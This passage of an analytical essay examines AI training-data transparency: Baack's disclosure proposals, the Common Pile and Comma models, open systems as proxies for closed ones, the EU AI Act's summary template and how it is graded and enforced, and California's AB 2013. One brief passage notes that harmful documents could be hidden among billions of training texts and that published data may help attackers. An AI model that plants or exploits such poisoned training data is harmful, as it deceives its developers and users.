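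Baack and colleagues recommend recording what was removed, giving every text an identifier and urging users to switch to the newest version. They don't claim that these steps solve the problem, and they list the harm from old copies that stay online as an open question. They also warn that large-scale withdrawals could make open datasets less competitive. Current signals to crawlers mostly cover whether they may visit a site, not how they may use its text, so a publisher who objects to commercial AI often blocks nonprofit archives too.

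### Common Pile and Common Corpus

Finding text for the third tier is slow. A web page may link to a Creative Commons licence that covers only one photograph on it, and no automatic method can reliably detect this. EleutherAI's Common Pile nevertheless drew on 52 crawls from Common Crawl and kept about 260 million pages with Creative Commons licences, containing about 222 billion words.

Books are harder still. Many American books published after 1929 are free to use because nobody renewed their copyright, but the renewal records are full of scanning errors and inconsistent numbers. EleutherAI used a language model to read them. It got 96.58% of titles and 97.20% of registration numbers right, and the team assumed that a book would wrongly count as free only if both were wrong:

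$$(1-0.9658)\times(1-0.9720)\approx 0.001$$

That is about 400 of the 424,059 books. The calculation also assumes that the two kinds of error are independent, which is doubtful because a bad scan can cause both. If every misread number came with a misread title, the error rate would be 2.8%, or nearly 12,000 books. Even openly licensed datasets therefore carry some legal risk, and the paper proposes a "safe harbor" that would give their makers time to correct mistakes.

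When the paper appeared in January 2025, its authors knew of no model trained on such text at a meaningful scale. Such models followed in June 2025, when EleutherAI and its partners released Common Pile along with two seven-billion-parameter models called Comma, one trained on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. Both performed comparably to models of the same size trained on unlicensed text with a similar amount of computation, such as the first LLaMA and Llama 2. Common Corpus, a multilingual collection of roughly two trillion tokens from the French company Pleias, has been used to train smaller models.

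EleutherAI created Common Pile partly to answer AI companies that said a good LLM could not be trained without copyrighted material. Comma refutes that claim for models of 2023 standard, but it does not show that openly licensed text would be enough for a leading 2026 model, which would need far more data.

Limiting a dataset to openly licensed text also introduces biases. *Common Corpus* (2025) lists several other openly licensed collections, including Common Pile, all of which are only in English. Common Pile's academic papers come overwhelmingly from the natural sciences, mathematics and law, because scholars in the humanities and social sciences have different publishing customs. Its older books contain the prejudices of their time. Builders still have to decide whether they should use a text that an open licence permits them to use.

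### Open systems as proxies

In the talk of October 2025, Baack offered a way to study closed models without their makers' help. He argued that open systems can serve as proxies, because open and closed systems remain similar in design and in how their builders select data. A researcher who finds the points at which people make decisions in an open project has probably found the same points in a closed one. Baack gave three reasons for the similarity:

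- **Shared roots.** Many open projects began by recreating what companies had published. EleutherAI's Pile, for example, imitated the training data of GPT-3.
- **Strategic capture.** Companies want open projects to remain compatible with their technology. Meta released PyTorch, a software toolkit for building models, and can easily adopt improvements that outsiders make with it.
- **Competition.** Rivals of the leading American companies use openness to catch up. Baack's example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose published advances keep open projects close to the industry's methods.

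The argument works well for questions about what builders can do. Every builder who uses web text must choose a language filter, a quality threshold and a policy on toxic pages. Outsiders can also run experiments on open models that they cannot run on closed ones, such as training twice on different data. Once O'Brien and colleagues had shown that filtering out dangerous biology is effective and takes little compute, regulators could reasonably ask closed developers whether they do it.

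The proxy works less well as a guide to what a particular company did. Of Baack's three reasons, only the shared roots directly concern data, and they are weakening. EleutherAI could imitate GPT-3's data because OpenAI had described it, but nobody can imitate GPT-5's data in the same way. The proxy therefore depends on some of the disclosure it is supposed to replace. PyTorch makes software similar but does not determine which texts people use for training, and DeepSeek has published weights and methods but not its training data.

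The training data of open and closed models has probably diverged as well. Baack and colleagues mention exclusive licensing deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and GPT-5's training data includes material from partners and users, according to its system card. Open projects have no such deals or material. Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that high-quality proprietary data improves models, and add that its owners are unlikely to let anyone publish it. Some developers of open models have responded by publishing most of their data and keeping the rest private.

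Synthetic data, which one model generates to train another, complicates the comparison further. A company can generate it with an unreleased model and undisclosed instructions. Open projects also use synthetic data, often from opaque models, so even a dataset that can be downloaded in full may contain text whose origins nobody can trace. An outsider can reasonably infer from an open system that a closed developer faced a certain choice, but not how it chose.

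### Power and governance

Baack starts from a criticism of openness that he and Kasia Odrozek cite. Widder and colleagues argued in 2023 that even the most open AI systems do not by themselves change who holds power in the field. Training a large model remains expensive, and open projects rely on tools that big companies control, such as Meta's PyTorch and Microsoft's GitHub. Baack accepts this but wants to make use of the dependence, because it also keeps open systems similar enough to study. He also asks the open-source community to resist companies that call their models open while withholding what researchers need.

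Odrozek, who had led the 2025 paper with Baack, gave the second half of the talk and said that serving as a proxy was too modest a role for open projects. She wants them to test better ways of governing data. Her example was the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where communities decide who may use their data, for what purpose and on what terms. She acknowledged that calling restricted access "open" may sound contradictory, but argued that unrestricted access can amount to exploitation when a community has little power.

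The two halves of the joint talk are harder to combine than it suggests. The more closely open systems resemble closed ones, the better they work as proxies, but Odrozek wants them to be different. Researchers would learn little about how a company filters the web from a dataset collected with a community's consent. Such a dataset could, however, show that a fairer method is practical, which would address the criticism about power more directly than Baack's half does.

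### The risks of full transparency

Zingg and colleagues question whether publishing everything makes a model more trustworthy. Users of open-source software can check that a program came from the published code. This is harder with an LLM because training twice on the same data usually gives slightly different weights, and few organisations could afford to repeat the training. A developer could therefore publish one dataset and train on another. Someone could also hide a few harmful documents among billions of ordinary ones, where reviewers would be unlikely to find them.

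Openness can also help attackers by revealing more about the system they want to exploit. Developers have no simple, reliable way to fix a flaw in a model and cannot recall copies already downloaded. Zingg and colleagues conclude that no level of transparency is best for every purpose, and suggest that an open model with closed data may sometimes be the right choice.

Much of this concerns published weights, which Baack does not ask closed companies to release. He asks for an account of sources and filters, which is less useful to an attacker. Verification is a bigger problem for his proposal. Outsiders can use such an account to judge whether the developer's choices were good, but they have to trust that it describes the data the model was actually trained on. Honest disclosure also exposes a company to lawsuits that competitors may escape by disclosing nothing, and a legal duty on all of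 them to disclose would at least remove that disadvantage.

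## The EU AI Act's training-data summaries

Since 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose AI models (those that can do many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots) to publish a summary of their training data.

Baack's 2024 texts mention regulation only briefly. In the 2025 paper, Baack and colleagues cite a proposal for implementing the EU rule in a footnote to their principle on reproducibility. Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller of the think tank Open Future wrote the proposal with Maximilian Gahntz, who leads the Mozilla Foundation's work on AI policy. Keller and Gahntz also contributed to the 2025 paper, so Baack worked closely with people who made the legal argument, but he didn't make it himself.

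### What Article 53(1)(d) requires

Article 53(1)(d) requires every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. This requirement also applies to providers of free and open-source models, although the Act exempts them from some other duties.

The article does not define "sufficiently detailed". According to Recital 107, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". It should list the main datasets, describe the other sources in prose, and help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to exercise their rights, while taking account of trade secrets. These aims conflict because the details most useful to outsiders are often the ones developers least want competitors to see. The Act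 left the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for general-purpose AI, to work out a compromise in the form it had to write for the summaries.

The duty to publish a training-data summary took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, while models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. The AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, and can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

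### The Open Future and Mozilla blueprint

Warso, Keller and Gahntz published their proposal in June 2024, over a year before the official form, and updated it that September. Open Future's *Towards Robust Training Data Transparency* (2024) explains that the requirement began as a demand from copyright organisations. The three authors argue that other people also have legitimate interests, including privacy, scientific freedom, protection from discrimination, and respect for cultural and linguistic diversity.

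This wider reading brings the law closer to Baack's concerns, because a form written only for copyright holders could leave out whose language and perspectives a model reflects.

The proposal came with a blueprint for the form. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets and had input into the blueprint, describes the proposed questions about the data's sources, diversity and processing in its commentary *EU Training Data Transparency*. The commentary also defends listing the web domains that supplied the most text. In FineWeb, an open dataset covering about four million domains, the largest 1,000 account for 13% of pages and the largest 10,000 for 28%. A fairly short list can therefore show outsiders a good deal about a crawl, and a developer can produce it without guessing what they will want to investigate.

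### The Commission's template

The AI Office consulted widely, drawing over 430 responses in 2024 and later comments from 111 stakeholders. The result was the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), published on 24 July 2025. The Commission accepted that the summary should serve more than copyright, and named data protection, non-discrimination, linguistic diversity, research and competition as well. How much a developer has to reveal depends on where the data came from:

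- **Public datasets.** Developers name and link to each large one. A dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or images. They describe the rest in general terms.
- **Data they scraped themselves.** They name their crawlers, describe how these treat paywalls and opt-outs, and give the dates of collection. They also list the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.
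- **Licensed data.** They state that they have licensing deals and which types of content these cover.
- **Other private datasets.** They name these only if their use is publicly known, and otherwise describe them.
- **User data.** They state whether they trained on it and which of their services it came from.
- **Synthetic data.** They name any model on the market that generated it and give some information about unreleased ones.

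The table compares the template with what Baack wants developers to disclose.

| Baack's demand | What the template requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Named sources | Names of large public datasets and top scraped domains, but few private sources | Meets for large public datasets, partly meets for the rest |
| Crawls used | A link to the dataset and a general account of how the developer chose parts of it | Partly meets |
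| Filtering steps | A general description of how the developer removed illegal content and respected opt-outs | Partly meets |
| Reasons for filtering | Nothing | Omits |
| Regional or language statistics | A description of languages, and of regions where the information is relevant and readily available | Partly meets |

The template usually reveals whether a developer used Common Crawl, but is less clear about which crawls. The Commission gives "snapshots of common crawl" as an example of public datasets, without explaining whether each snapshot counts separately. If each does, and a developer trains on 104 crawls of equal size, the number Olmo 3's developers started with, each would make up less than 1% of the total and be too small to require naming. But the Commission forbids splitting a dataset to avoid reporting it, so the developer probably has to report Common Crawl as a whole. Even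 then, a general account of the selection would be enough.

The most serious omission is filtering for quality. The template covers measures against illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, but explicitly excludes "data selection practices". The word list used to filter C4 mostly targets legal pornography, so a developer using a similar list today would not have to disclose it. The same is true of a classifier like the one used to filter Pile-CC.

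A developer who trains on C4 has to name it, and readers can then look up the filtering rules Google published. But a developer who filters Common Crawl privately has to report only Common Crawl, because the template does not treat the filtered result as a new dataset. Developers with the resources to build their own filters can therefore reveal less than those who use someone else's.

The European Commission deliberately left this out because it regards the precise way developers curate data as commercially sensitive. It also justifies the short section on licensed data by pointing out that rights holders already know about their own contracts. That is reasonable if the purpose is to protect copyright, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know whose writing a company chose to buy.

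Developers don't have to disclose the mix of sources. For text, they tick one of three size ranges, and the middle one runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens. A summary like this of GPT-3's training data would have hidden the difference between the text OpenAI collected and the mix it trained on.

The template comes closer to meeting Baack's wish to see both pre-training and fine-tuning data, because it covers every stage of training. A company that modifies another provider's model enough to count as the provider of a new one reports the data it added and links to the original summary where one exists. If every company complied, a reader could trace the data from the base model to the finished chatbot. However, developers can describe the human feedback used in fine-tuning in a short narrative, and the template does not require them to report the instructions given to the people who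 supplied it or their working conditions.

### The first summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, developed a way to grade the summaries. Mozilla funded the work, but Baack is not one of its authors. The method uses 242 small checks, such as whether the provider gives a contact address. An evaluator awards 1 for sufficient information, 0.5 for partly sufficient and 0 for insufficient, and each check has a weight for its importance. The percentage for a group of checks is essentially

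$$100\times\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the mark for check $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. Checks that do not apply to a model drop out. The transparency score covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The usefulness score covers how easily people can obtain and understand the information.

By 20 January 2026, the researchers had found only five documents to grade:

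| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Microsoft's document was sparse and left out whole sections. Microsoft answered a question about public data by stating that it follows the law on personal information. It titled the document only "Data Summary" and never presented it as the summary required by the Act. Blankvoort and colleagues graded it because it resembled the template and outsiders would probably mistake it for the required summary. The F reflects the document's poor quality but does not show that Microsoft broke the law, because Phi-4 was released before August 2025 and its official summary is not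 due until August 2027.

The middle of the ranking is also less certain than the precise scores make it look. The researchers describe the overall score as the average of the section scores, but their published figures do not match this. Bielik's section scores for usefulness average 83.5%, but its published overall score is 71.1%. SmolLM3's average 69.8%, but its published overall score is 86.0%. Apertus comes first and Phi-4 last whether the published scores or the recalculated averages are used.

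A good grade means a provider filled in the Commission's form well. Bria AI earned an A for usefulness partly because it trained only on licensed data, for which the form requires very little information. The evaluators also graded the documents without checking them against the training data. Still, the results weaken any claim that the form is too burdensome, since small teams with far less money than OpenAI or Google completed it.

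Bielik is also an example of how training-data documentation can be incomplete when one developer builds on another's model. SpeakLeash, an open collaboration, built Bielik on a model from the French company Mistral and described the data it had added, but the researchers found no summary from Mistral.

In March, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that they had found no training-data summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta or xAI. Some companies had published a paragraph or two about their data with other documentation. They suspected that the companies were taking advantage of the year in which the duty to publish summaries applied but the Commission could not enforce it.

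### Enforcement since August 2026

That year ended on 2 August 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the AI Office had been very cooperative with providers until then. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

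Some of these requests concerned training data. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the companies included developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. She did not name them. Many developers had by then given only cursory information about their training data, and some had given none. A company that ignores a formal request receives another, and then risks a fine for not answering.

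Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter that urged EU leaders in November to follow the Commission's requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. The signatories were mainly worried about dangerous capabilities, but they also said that the EU relies heavily on what providers declare about themselves and needs the capacity to check it. The same problem affects the training-data summaries.

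The Commission is also considering changes to copyright law. It invited comments until 3 November on several issues, including the use of protected works in AI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a list of points for that consultation, calls for best practices and mechanisms to implement the summary requirement. Blankvoort and colleagues want the AI Office to host all the summaries on one portal, because they had to search websites, model repositories and technical reports to find five.

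California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level information about their datasets, including the sources, the purpose each source serves, and whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material. It also covers cleaning and filtering, which brings it closer than the EU template to what Baack wants, but its enforcement is much weaker. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that the law provides no standard form and assigns no agency to enforce it. The state's attorney general would probably have to rely on California's general law against unfair competition, under which penalties reach $2,500 per violation. Copyright owners can sue only if the failure to disclose itself cost them money, and they cannot collect the civil penalties.

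### Three disclosure fallacies

Shen and colleagues consider transparency crucial for accountability, but argue that disclosure under current laws cannot achieve all that lawmakers hope. They describe the gaps between these hopes and the results as fallacies.

The specification gap is the gap between a law's goals and the information it requires developers to disclose. A novelist cannot tell from a general description of the training data whether a model was trained on her book. She needs a way to search the dataset for it, which no current law requires developers to provide. A general description is also not enough to test whether the data represents a society, which requires a large random sample or the full dataset.

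A recent European case illustrates the first problem. The publisher Like Company sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and a Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether training on press articles was lawful. Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court that the questions about training were hypothetical, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). A summary could help such a publisher if its website was among the top 10% of scraped domains. Otherwise the publisher would have to ask the developer, and the Commission only recommends that developers answer.

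Baack mostly avoids this fallacy. He wants outsiders to be able to judge how builders chose and filtered their data, and Shen and colleagues accept that descriptions are enough to learn what steps a developer took to improve quality. He also admits that knowing the sources would not reveal which of them caused a racist remark. His request for regional statistics is more open to this criticism. People could use them to notice that a dataset neglects a continent, but not to establish that it represents the continents it includes.

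The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what anyone checks. Advocates of AI transparency often compare it to nutrition labels, but Shen and colleagues regard those labels as a warning. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random checks, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

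Training-data summaries are hard to check. A model can memorise a text without reproducing it, and it can complete a passage word for word even if that passage was not in its training data. Someone with access only to the model therefore can't reliably tell whether the developer's summary is complete. The AI Office can check that a provider filled in the template correctly, but the Act does not expect it to investigate whether particular works went into the training data. Developers may also decide that the penalty for withholding information would cost less than the lawsuits that honest disclosure could bring.

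Baack's argument is weakest on verification and enforcement. He explains what builders should disclose but hardly addresses who would check the disclosures or what should happen to a builder who lies. The AI Act provides the penalties his proposals lack but leaves most of the verification problem unsolved.

The impact gap arises when disclosure does not change behaviour. Few consumers will read a long account of training data. Even those who do may find no better product to switch to, because most developers train on as much of the web as they can. Companies can also comply in ways that help nobody. When US law required labels to declare sesame, manufacturers began to list it more often, since they were less likely to be punished for declaring too much than too little. An AI developer could similarly list thousands of sources without indicating which ones mattered.

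Baack writes for researchers, builders and civil society rather than relying on consumers. Shen and colleagues likewise recommend that laws serve journalists, academics and nonprofits who can interpret complicated disclosures for others. The filtering organisations Baack proposes would also create some of the missing alternatives, at least for builders who want better data. But builders kept using C4 after its audit was published, and the EU's summaries would not require them to stop. A developer whose disclosed filters look careless would have little reason to change them unless it feared bad publicity or a lawsuit.
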